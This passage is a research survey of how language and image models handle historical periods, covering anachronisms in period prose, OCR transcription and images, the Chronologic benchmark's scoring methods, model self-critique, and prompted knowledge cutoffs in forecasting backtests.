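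Still, there is good reason to expect fine-tuning to change style more than content. Every period passage contains period syntax and vocabulary, so every example pushes the model's style in the same direction. The cause of beri-beri might come up in only one passage, and the researchers had withheld the genuine answer to each test question. Nothing in the other passages trains the model to stop using its knowledge of vitamins. Underwood and colleagues cite Fittschen and colleagues, who also found leakage (later knowledge appearing where an earlier date was meant to exclude it) in models fine-tuned on historical text.

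These results are for models from 2024, and later models imitate period style far better. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues also used a dating model to judge style. GPT-4o's answers sounded about 79 years too modern on average, compared with 4 years for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 finding that prompting alone cannot produce period prose is therefore out of date. The gap between style and content may matter more now, because readers have fewer stylistic clues that a passage is not authentic.

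### When "old" is a single style

A model can also recognise that a text is old without placing it in the right period. Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, found a clear example when eleven models transcribed 1,030 scanned pages from Russian books of the second half of the eighteenth century. The books used the Civil font, which Peter the Great introduced between 1708 and 1710 and which dropped several letters of the older Church Slavonic alphabet. The models are unlikely to have memorised the text, because the pages came from a limited-access collection and had no published transcriptions.

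The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.36 percent of characters wrong, while existing text-recognition programs got at least 21 percent wrong unless Levchenko trained them on these books. As Levchenko expected, the models modernised the spelling. For example, they kept the letter ї, common in the books of the 1750s to 1770s, at most 30 percent of the time and usually replaced it with the simpler і. More surprisingly, several models also inserted medieval letters that were not on the page and that Peter's reform had removed decades earlier.

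Levchenko reports in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) that GPT-4o did this in 59 percent of its files. The medieval letter little yus tended to replace the ordinary "ya" in reflexive verb endings, and omega appeared in prepositions and prefixes, where a medieval scribe might have used them. The models had evidently learned some older Russian spelling but applied it to the wrong century. OpenAI's models also inserted ё, which Levchenko dates to after 1797, so their transcriptions could combine letters from before and after the period of most of the books.

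Levchenko suggests that training causes this. Russian text online mixes medieval, eighteenth-century and modern spelling, mostly without labels for the period. A model therefore learns to associate rare, striking letters with old text in general, and may produce them on any page it identifies as old, regardless of the century. Worn type and faded ink probably add to the errors.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed too. The simplest prompt asked the models to preserve the "Old Russian orthography" of an eighteenth-century book, but scholars normally use "Old Russian" for the medieval language. A longer prompt in Russian explained the reform and stated that Church Slavonic letters such as omega and little yus should be absent. With this prompt, the average number of insertions fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, a difference that could be due to chance. The longer prompt clearly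 made the models better at keeping letters that did belong to the period, so telling a model what to preserve seems to have worked better than telling it what to leave out.

Levchenko goes further and argues that models cannot learn which period a spelling belongs to unless their training text is dated. The differences between models make this hard to accept. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.06 medieval insertions per document and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.32, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.02 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made none. If undated training text made the error unavoidable, all of them should have made it. However, the absence of insertions doesn't show that Claude understood the reform, since a model that only copies the text it is given would also insert nothing.

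A date label of a few words can change what a model expects from a text. Levchenko's *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, on Italian books from 1610 to 1689. For a small Qwen model, the original sentences had on average 2.4 times the perplexity of modernised versions. Adding a label such as "Italian text from 1687" cut the perplexity of the originals by about 60 percent, or roughly 1.3 bits of surprisal per token. A model that treats "old" as a single style could show the same drop, because the label need only tell it that the text isn't modern. Showing that the model used the year would require comparing the correct label with one that was wrong by a century or two.

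### Period looks and modern objects

Image generators show the same split between style and content, and it is easier to see in pictures. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) asked three text-to-image models to depict 100 everyday activities in ten periods, five of them centuries from the seventeenth to the twenty-first and five of them decades between the 1910s and the 1990s. Each prompt had the form "A person listening to music in the 18th century" and didn't mention a visual style. Each model made ten images per prompt, for a total of 30,000.

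The researchers trained a classifier to sort the images into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, with black-and-white photographs as a separate group. They measured how strongly one style dominated each period. For the seventeenth century, 93 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion XL looked like engravings, while 88 percent of those from FLUX.1 Schnell and 86 percent of those from Stable Diffusion 3 looked like paintings. For the 1930s, all three models produced mostly black-and-white photographs. The models had learned how each period's surviving pictures look and used that look to depict the period itself.

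When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for photorealistic images and told it to avoid black and white, 83 percent of its seventeenth-century images still looked like engravings. The same instructions reduced the number of black-and-white photographs for the 1930s, but the most common style became painting instead of colour photography.

Images with a period look still contained modern objects, including headphones in the eighteenth century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. To count such errors, the researchers had GPT-4o list likely anachronisms for each prompt and write a yes-or-no question about each. Three models that can read images then answered the questions, and the majority answer was used. By this count, Stable Diffusion 3 put at least one anachronism in about 15 percent of its images for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, just over 20 percent for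 the nineteenth century and 25 percent for the 1930s. The rate for FLUX.1 stayed at 12 to 13 percent across the centuries, and the rate for Stable Diffusion XL stayed below 5 percent.

The activity in the prompt often seems to have mattered more than the date. In Stable Diffusion 3's seventeenth-century images, the procedure found modern ironing equipment every time it checked. People did iron clothes in the seventeenth century, but most pictures of ironing in a model's training data are probably recent. Some prompts also made mistakes more likely. "A person navigating using a device" suggests a phone to most present-day readers too, even though a compass would fit.

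The rates are rough estimates. The automatic verdicts agreed with the majority of human judges on 75 percent of a sample of Stable Diffusion 3's images. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić consider this well above chance, but if people saw anachronisms in only about a fifth of the images, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them about 80 percent of the time. GPT-4o's list of likely anachronisms was also incomplete, so the procedure could miss objects that weren't on it.

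The differences between the three models are still large enough to be informative, and the results for the 1930s count against the idea that a strong period style helps to keep the content in period. Black-and-white photographs made up 79 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's images for that decade and 73 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's, so the two had almost equally strong period looks. Yet 25 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's images had anachronisms, compared with no more than 6.4 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's. Stable Diffusion XL did have the most uniform look for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and also the fewest anachronisms, which might suggest that style helps, since the training images that taught it to imitate engravings would contain few modern objects.

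## Can a model recognise what is wrong with its own period writing?

A model that writes unconvincing period prose may still recognise that it is unconvincing. Underwood and colleagues tested this in *Chronologic*, the benchmark behind the examples of the 1861 engineer and the 1924 radio book. When they showed reasoning models one of their own poor answers beside a genuine one, the models picked the genuine one 71 to 84 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The meaning of this result depends on which answers counted as poor, which the researchers decided using a fairly elaborate scoring system.

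### Questions asked from a standpoint

The source texts include diaries, letters, newspapers, textbooks, trial records, novels and poems. Underwood and colleagues first chose books at random from a large digitised collection and discarded those by well-known authors, whose words a model might have memorised. They then added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. To check for memorisation, they blanked out 60 obscure names in passages from 16 of the books and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

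Each question comes with a metadata frame, a short description of its context. For a simple factual question, the frame may give only a date, a country and a type of book. Where people of the time disagreed, it also describes the author. One question asks how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the emergence of Western education in India. The frame names a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, who wrote that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's minute on education. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that gave Macaulay the credit. Both passages are genuine and fall within the benchmark's century, so a model can't choose between them based on which one sounds old.

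| What the model has to do | Questions | Score they count towards |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing sentence or phrase | 315 | Cloze |
| Supply the missing topic sentence of a paragraph | 44 | Cloze |
| Write a short passage on a given subject | 158 | Generation |
| Write dialogue for a character in a novel | 115 | Generation |
| State a fact or define a term | 94 | Knowledge |
| Draw a conclusion, for example in arithmetic or grammar | 78 | Knowledge |
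| Decline a question that nobody could have answered yet | 62 | Knowledge |

### The antenna that did not exist yet

The 62 questions that a model should decline are the most direct test of leakage. In the 1924 radio textbook example, the listed wrong answers include compact size, high sensitivity and directivity, all real advantages of the ferrite rod antenna (a coil of wire wound on a rod of magnetic ceramic). To pass, the model has to recall roughly when the antenna appeared, compare that with 1924, and reply "insufficient information".

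The prompt makes this easier by advising models to reply "insufficient information" whenever the question was unanswerable in its context. But the same advice accompanies ordinary factual questions, so a model that always gives that reply will get those wrong. One such question is what title Philip V held before he became king of Spain, answered from the standpoint of an American encyclopedia of 1897. The right answer is Duke of Anjou.

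Underwood and colleagues give no separate score for these 62 questions, but the combined Knowledge score sets some limits if it is a plain average over its 234 questions. A model that always replied "insufficient information" would score 26.5. Both versions of Talkie (20.3 and 22.6) and the small Qwen 2.5 7B (25.5) scored lower. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. Even if every point it lost came from the questions it should have declined, it got about 53 of the 62 right. The best current models therefore seldom answer questions like the one about the ferrite rod antenna when they should decline, at least when the prompt has reminded them that they may.

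### How the style score works

To score style, Underwood and colleagues trained a dating model on 66,000 passages, 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s. Its error on a single short text averages 16.7 years, so they don't rely on its guess alone. If a question calls for an answer from 1880 and the dating model dates the answer to 1907, they collect genuine passages of similar length published within ten years of 1880 and check the dating model's errors on them. If it dates only one in twenty of those passages 27 or more years too late, the answer is at the 95th percentile.

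If a model's answers were just like genuine prose, their percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let W be the distance between the model's actual spread and a perfectly even one, and let W₀ be the distance that genuine passages typically show in a sample of the same size. The score, called date fidelity, is:

date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

W reaches its maximum of 0.5, giving a score of 0, when every answer looks later than all the matching genuine passages or every answer looks earlier than all of them. If every answer looked as old as the median genuine passage, W would be 0.25 and the score would be only about 50. A model therefore loses points if its answers are all equally typical of their date, because genuine writers vary more.

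### How the content score works

For 520 of the simpler questions, a judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the model's answer with the genuine one without being told which is which. The model's answer passes if the judge picks it or calls a tie. In trials with answers of known quality, the judge passed 2.7 percent of wrong answers. The researchers estimate that it rejects 4.2 percent of valid ones.

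The other 346 questions, which include all the written passages and dialogue, often have several partly acceptable answers. For these, Underwood and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. Each answer has a strength θ, and the probability that answer i beats answer j depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two answers of equal strength each win half the time, and an answer that is stronger by 3 wins about 95 percent of the time. For each question, the researchers first build a scale from reference answers, some genuine and some at least partly wrong. Another judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares every pair in both orders, using a list of reasons for rejecting answers. The researchers then estimate the strengths from its choices. For the question about coastal artillery in 1861, they came out like this:

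| Reference answer | Strength θ | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Passage from Barnard's 1861 book | 4.33 | None |
| Another passage from the same book | 1.40 | None |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 5 | 1.34 | Sums up Barnard's whole argument too neatly |
| Imitation by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 | "Knows too much about the future" |
| Text from 1873 | −2.33 | Uses British terms and takes very large rifled guns for granted |
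| Text from 1864 | −3.12 | Concerns attacks on earthworks, not ships |

The judge then compares each new answer with all six. GPT-4o recommended keeping both kinds of gun "until rifled technology matures further". Its paragraph beat the texts from 1864 and 1873 but lost to the imitations by both other models, which gave it a strength of −1.65. The judge gives no reasons, but the researchers suspect that the phrase about technology maturing counted against it for the same reason that Gemini's confidence did.

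The last step turns the strength into a score between 0 and 1. If Δ is the answer's strength minus the average strength of the genuine answers, the score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bΔ)))

The researchers set a so that a genuine answer of average strength scores 0.9. They chose 0.9 to make the scale comparable with the rest of the benchmark; otherwise, the average genuine answer would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65. GPT-4o's paragraph, with a Δ of about −4.5, scored 0.159. These figures imply that b is about 0.86, which would give the weaker of Barnard's two passages a score of only about 0.72.

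The artillery question also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as too much knowledge of the future. It quotes a line from the 1861 document, "Are not rifled guns destined to supersede all smooth-bore guns?", so the idea was already around in 1861, and Gemini's mistake was to treat it as settled. In their note on Gemini's paragraph, the editors also mention its fairly modern syntax and suggest that a language model wrote it. The judge uses such notes to score new answers, so the content score also partly measures style.

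Six human readers checked the scale by ranking 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with the automatic ranking 68.9 percent of the time and with each other 66.7 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately included many close pairs, so the low figures are partly expected. The automatic scale seems about as reliable as one human reader, and neither is very reliable on this task.

### Near-perfect style, weaker content

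The table gives results for some of the models Underwood and colleagues tested. The human authenticity score comes from a second classifier, which they trained to distinguish genuine period prose from imitations by language models. A high score means a model's answers resemble human writing. The table includes no Anthropic models because Claude models did the judging.

| Model | Date fidelity | Human authenticity | Knowledge | Generation |
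|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 5.7 | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 11.9 | 68.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 98.9 | 88.4 | 62.7 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7 | 27.4 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.8 | 24.0 | 94.4 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 28.7 | 92.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 23.7 | 96.1 | 71.4 |

GPT-6 Astra's prose is almost impossible to tell from genuine prose by its apparent date, but its passages score 71.4, while genuine ones average about 90. This gap may be smaller than it sounds. When two models are compared, each 10-point lead in Generation score makes a human reader about 5 percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. If the same holds for genuine passages, readers would prefer them to Astra's about 59 percent of the time.

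The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's results show more clearly that a model can match a period's style without getting the content right. After training on 340 examples based on period books, it scored very well on both measures of style, but only 53.8 on Generation, and its Knowledge score fell by about 6 points.

The best models' period writing is often still recognisable as imitation because it exaggerates. Underwood and colleagues found that characters in imitated nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and that female characters become unusually pious. The models exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day manners. An answer written as if for a theosophical magazine of 1903 has a related fault. It gives the doctrine correctly but begins "According to Theosophical doctrine", whereas a theosophist writing for other theosophists would simply have stated it. Both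 imitations draw on something true about the period but present it as an outsider would.

In the experiment with shuffled frames, GPT-5.4's Generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it received the wrong context, but its date fidelity fell only from 94.2 to 91.0. If the researchers measured date fidelity against each question's true date, a model that followed a false date should have scored much lower. Perhaps the model could infer the period from the wording of the questions, or the false dates were often close to the true ones, since two-thirds of the questions come from 1881 to 1930.

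### Choosing against their own answers

For the recognition test, Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below 0.5 and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between it and the genuine answer. Claude's judgments can't have produced the high accuracy directly, because the right choice was always the genuine historical text, but they did determine which answers entered the test. An answer that Claude had already found clearly inferior is probably easier for any strong model to reject. The researchers give no matching figure for answers that scored above 0.5, so it's hard to know whether the models were responding to particular faults or would have preferred the genuine passage anyway.

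Testing only failed answers may also exaggerate how much better models are at recognising errors in period writing than at avoiding them. Each answer failed on one attempt, and the same model might have done better on a second.

By choosing Barnard's paragraph over their own, the models went against the common tendency of judge models to favour their own output, which St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. They tested whether up to 21 models could recognise their own writing, and found that the models were more accurate when they saw two texts side by side than when they saw one alone. They also found that models tended to claim whichever text they considered better. With pairs of texts, the models' quality ratings accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the variation in recognition accuracy, depending on the type of text. A choice between two texts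 can therefore reflect a general impression of quality, and a model that prefers Barnard's paragraph to its own may not have noticed anything wrong with the date.

### The wrong era, or the wrong kind of author?

The models may also have been detecting machine prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written each of 860 documents. On the prose, GPT-4o was right 55 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 75 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 94 percent, where guessing would give about 50. Choosing between two texts should be easier than judging one, so a model might well reject 71 to 84 percent of its own poor answers without noticing any misplaced facts. However, the documents in the larger collection behind that sample averaged 751 words, while many *Chronologic* answers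 are only a sentence or two, which gives a model much less evidence.

Models seem to rely little on dates when they recognise machine prose. When Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, the three strongest models they tried each changed no more than four of their 190 verdicts about the prose, about as many as changed when the same prompt was run again.

*Chronologic* reports that even GPT-6 Astra, with its near-perfect date fidelity, scored only 23.7 on human authenticity. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving that measure much weight because fine-tuning improves it easily, but it does show that models' imitations of period writing share features a small classifier can detect. A reasoning model could presumably detect them too.

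The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score is evidence that Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, did more than mark down machine prose. If it had done only that, the fine-tuned model should have outscored GPT-5.6 on Generation, because its answers looked far more human to the classifier. Instead, it scored 18 points lower. There is no similar check on models judging their own work.

The closest look at what models notice is an informal exercise based on *Arthur's Ladies' Home Magazine*, published in Philadelphia in 1871. Underwood and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences mentioning sleeves and told it that two were authentic and two were impostors, which might come from a language model or from a book of another period. Claude identified both impostors, which a random guess would do one time in six.

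Claude explained its rejection of the machine-written sentence mostly by pointing to signs of machine prose. The sentence described a sleeve without naming a fabric or a type of sleeve, and it ended with the empty compliment "which gives a light and graceful effect". Claude added that no single anachronism gave the sentence away, although it also thought the sleeve combined the fashions of two different decades. A human wrote the other impostor, and Claude rejected it by detecting anachronisms rather than machine style. It placed the sentence in Britain between about 1825 and 1835, because "pelisse" and "gros de Naples" were no longer current names for a garment and a silk by the 1870s.

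It is also a single example, and the researchers do not say which model wrote the machine-written sentence, so Claude may not have been judging its own work. Claude's explanations may not describe how it reached its choice. Underwood's group calls such explanations slightly theatrical, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six models that misjudged an author's age, found that a model's explanation of its error could fail to match its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. It also found that models looked more competent when choosing between answers than when responding freely to the same material.

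### Are models better critics than writers?

Underwood and colleagues contrast their result with the claim in *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. That paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants on two versions of the same tasks, one requiring a written answer and one requiring a choice among several answers. On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse at choosing the right one. GPT-4 also chose much less accurately when the wrong answers were subtle. On a summarising task, its accuracy fell from 100 percent with obviously wrong options to 19 percent with subtle ones.

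The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The paradox compares models with people. If a model and a person write equally well, the person should be clearly better at recognising good answers:

g(human) = g(model) ⇒ u(human) − u(model) > ε

Here g is performance at generating answers, u is performance at understanding them, and ε is a reasonably large margin. A model can be better at recognising than at producing and still satisfy this condition, as long as people are better still at recognising. West and colleagues found that image models chose correct pictures more reliably than they generated them, but counted this in favour of the paradox because people chose better than the models did. *Chronologic* has no human scores for writing or choosing, so it can't show whether the paradox holds for period prose. Its results do count against the simpler idea that models generally write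 better than they judge.

Underwood's group suggests two possible reasons for the difference from 2023. Period writing may be unusually easy to criticise and hard to produce, or reasoning models may have changed the balance between the two skills. Later work suggests that reasoning is not the whole explanation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight small open models. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when they later trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it before the ability to confirm it. Among commercial models, extra reasoning effort did not close the gap between stating and confirming facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent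 of the wrong ones.

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version in the training text. The models then stated only the new version but still accepted both as true. Historical change often looks similar in training data, because a new explanation of a disease appears without a note retracting every older one. A model trained on such data might give the modern explanation of beri-beri when imitating a 1910 encyclopedia, yet accept the fungal explanation when shown it. This would produce some of the pattern in *Chronologic*, though a model can accept an old belief without knowing when people held it. Commercial models showed slight signs of this confusion with the American singles chart. They rejected a random wrong song from the top ten more often than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

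Whether recognition is easier than production seems to depend on exactly what the model has to recognise. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models judged a proposed answer more reliably than they listed all the acceptable ones, but it cites a software-testing study in which models were better at writing checks for programs than at judging whether existing checks were correct.

### Finding a fault without a genuine passage to compare

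Outside a test, a model writing as an engineer of 1861 has to detect errors in its own paragraph without Barnard's text to compare it with. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. The recognition test in *Chronologic* covers at most the first step, and makes that step easier by including the genuine passage.

The hardest part of self-correction may be finding the fault. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had 34 models revise their answers to 1,000 difficult problems, including essays and legal questions, and marked each version against a checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 percentage points over five rounds when it had to find its own faults. When told which checklist items they had missed, most of the larger models rose above 90 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 percent. Newer models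 may well do better unaided. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) did find improvement without outside feedback, most consistently on tasks where answers are easy to check, which is not the case when judging whether a paragraph is too confident for 1861.

Models also seem less likely to correct an error in their own writing than one in a user's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5 percent less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. Training examples for reasoning models contain many words like this, which may help to explain why these models criticise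 their own output more readily.

Results were much weaker for errors that models had made naturally, mostly in mathematics and factual answers. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of their own uncorrected errors when Tsui presented them as someone else's. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison with the 71 to 84 percent in *Chronologic*, but the contrast suggests that having a correct answer on the page can help a lot.

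A model's ability to recognise better writing can still improve its own writing if training makes use of it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen models wrote several stories for each prompt and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than a typical single attempt. The researchers then trained one model using its original version's preferences as the reward, adding new criteria one at a time so that the model couldn't just exploit the old ones. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5 percent of the time.

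Underwood's group hopes that more self-criticism of this general kind will produce the first convincing historical chatbots. But the training would correct only the faults that the judging model detected. If those were mainly machine-sounding phrases, training would remove them, but a simulated writer of 1861 would still be just as certain about which guns would win.

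## Can a model set aside what happened after a given date?

One could try to make the simulated writer of 1861 less certain about the guns by telling the model to ignore everything that happened later. Researchers call this a prompted knowledge cutoff. In a typical version, the user tells the model that its memory ends on a certain day and that it has never learned anything later, not even facts that seem obvious. This deletes nothing from the model. The instruction is just more text in the prompt, and whatever the model learned about later events can still affect its answer. (What the instruction does to the year a model represents internally is a separate question.)

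### Why forecasters want models to forget

Testing a model's predictions against future events takes months or years. Forecasters therefore often run a backtest, in which they ask the model to predict from a past date and score its answers immediately against what has happened since. Backtests are prone to look-ahead bias. A model trained in 2024 may have read which shares rose between 2018 and 2020, in which case it can pick the winners without any skill at forecasting and the backtest is worthless.

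Memory of past outcomes can greatly inflate a model's apparent profits. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) tested five fairly small models on the shares of five very large companies. Their method finds a prompt that brings out a model's memories of past outcomes, then reduces their influence on its forecasts. For the years the models had probably memorised, the largest average correction to a model's returns was −67.1 percent. For 2025, which came after their training data, the three larger models' average Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) changed by no more than 0.10. One would expect these results if the method removed memory and left any real skill alone.

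*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the drawbacks of other remedies. Hiding company names leaves subtler cues in place, limiting tests to events after the training cutoff leaves too few of them, and training a new model on old text is expensive. Telling a model to forget later events costs almost nothing, so it would be very useful if it worked.

A model that fully follows the instruction to ignore later events could still learn the outcome from the backtest itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question is being scored in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Date-restricted search results can also reveal later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan"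 and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

Training cutoffs are also less exact than they look. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, it answered that it had no record of one. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a November visit in October, or it may have learned the date in training but not given it at first.

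### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested prompted cutoffs in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, using three sets of questions, two wordings of the instruction and three models without reasoning training: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B.

| Set | Questions | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
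| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In what year do the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

For the factual and counterfactual sets, the model chooses between two answers, one that fits its real training cutoff and one that fits the as-of date. It succeeds if it changes its answer when told to use the as-of date. This rule is slightly too lenient, because a model that first gave the wrong answer could succeed by switching to the present-day answer. The researchers removed questions that none of three checking models could answer when given no cutoff, but that doesn't guarantee that every tested model knew the answers to the rest.

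For the semantic set, the model writes a definition in its own words, and software compares it with the old and new meanings. The model succeeds if the instruction moves its definition any distance towards the old meaning. Random changes in wording would do this about half the time, so the 70.0 percent success rate is only about 20 points above chance.

At least one factual answer looks wrong. One published example is whether Greenland belongs to the European Economic Community, with the answers "no" for 1970 and "yes" without a cutoff. Greenland joined with Denmark in 1973 but left in 1985, so both answers should be "no".

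The counterfactual set is the best test of whether a model tracks the state of the world. Japan held the Olympics in 2021 because the Covid-19 pandemic delayed them, but with an as-of date of 2018 the right answer is 2020, the year originally planned. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to connect the 2021 date with the pandemic, place the pandemic after 2018, and restore the original schedule. In another example, the as-of date is 2015 and the question is whether EU citizens will be able to work freely in the UK in 2021. The expected answer is yes, because the Brexit referendum has not yet taken place. In both cases, the model has to set aside the consequences of the later event as well as the event itself.

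Some questions in the set are weaker. One asks what year, as of 2019, the football tournament Euro 2020 is scheduled for, so a model can copy the answer from the name. Another asks for a prediction, as of 2021, of how Nvidia's shares would perform in 2023. The expected answer is gradual growth, but reasonable investors could have disagreed.

### Not knowing, not saying and working it out

A model could answer "2020" to the Olympics question for three different reasons. If its training text ended in 2018, it would not know about the pandemic. A model that does know about the pandemic could withhold that knowledge from its answer. Or it could work out what a well-informed person in 2018 would have expected, which requires knowing about the pandemic so that it can tell which later information to set aside.

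For a historical simulation, the user may want the model to work out what people expected at the time. A backtest is more demanding because the later outcome must not influence the forecast. Even if a model doesn't mention the outcome, its forecast can still be biased towards it.

The two-option questions can't distinguish between these explanations. They also make it easy to guess what the tester wants. If a model knows that the Games took place in 2021 and the user has just told it to forget everything after 2018, the other option is the obvious choice. The models' success rate of only 19.2 percent is therefore surprising.

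### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models did much better on the counterfactual set. The ranges below cover the two wordings of the instruction.

| Model | Trained to reason | Factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 76.4–81.6% | 12.5–15.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | 85.5–86.5% | 14.4–20.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 88.7–89.9% | 47.8–53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 84.1–84.6% | 70.1–72.3% |

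Comparing the two DeepSeek models is most informative, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. Their factual scores differ by only a few points, but R1's counterfactual score is about five times the other model's. Writing out the steps probably helps here, as it did with sorting events.

In forecasting, however, reasoning models seem to be worse at setting aside what they know. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and about 275 resolved after every cutoff. If the models had set aside what they knew, they should have forecast both groups equally well.

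The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, where p is the probability the model gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The models did far better on questions whose outcomes they could have learned in training. The instruction closed 48 percent of this gap overall, 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, possibly because elections and wars get so much coverage that models memorise them more deeply.

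Some of the remaining gap probably comes from having to predict further ahead, rather than from leakage. Every forecast was supposed to start from January 2023, but the first group of questions had resolved by April 2024, while the second resolved after January 2025. Even a model with no knowledge of events after January 2023 would therefore do worse on the second group. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally difficult (0.232 and 0.243), but the researchers used people's predictions from the first two weeks after each question opened, so people did not have to predict further ahead for the second group.

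A comparison between two models gives better evidence of leakage. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions from after both cutoffs. Some leakage therefore occurs, though its exact size is uncertain.

When all nine models answered directly, the three reasoning models had a larger average gap than the other six, 0.086 compared with 0.064. But when the researchers asked for step-by-step answers, an automatic check found no later information in 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' explanations. One example shows how an outcome might influence a forecast without appearing in the explanation. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that past conflicts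 suggested a chance of around 10 to 20 percent, then answered 4 percent. There was no ceasefire. A careful forecaster who didn't know the outcome might also have gone below 10 percent, so this one case proves little, but it shows why reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage.

The two findings are compatible. Reasoning can help a model identify the answer that fits 2018, which is all the Olympics question requires. But it does not stop the model's knowledge of an outcome from shifting a probability by a few points, and that shift improves the Brier score.

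### Asking the model to recall first

One remedy is to have the model write a short sentence before it answers. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions of this: self-recall, in which the model states its own cutoff, and question-recall, in which it lists a few relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The researchers added these steps to one of the original instructions and tested three models on the same three sets. They kept only the factual and counterfactual questions that every model had answered correctly without a cutoff. The table shows how often each model picked the right counterfactual answer.

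| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
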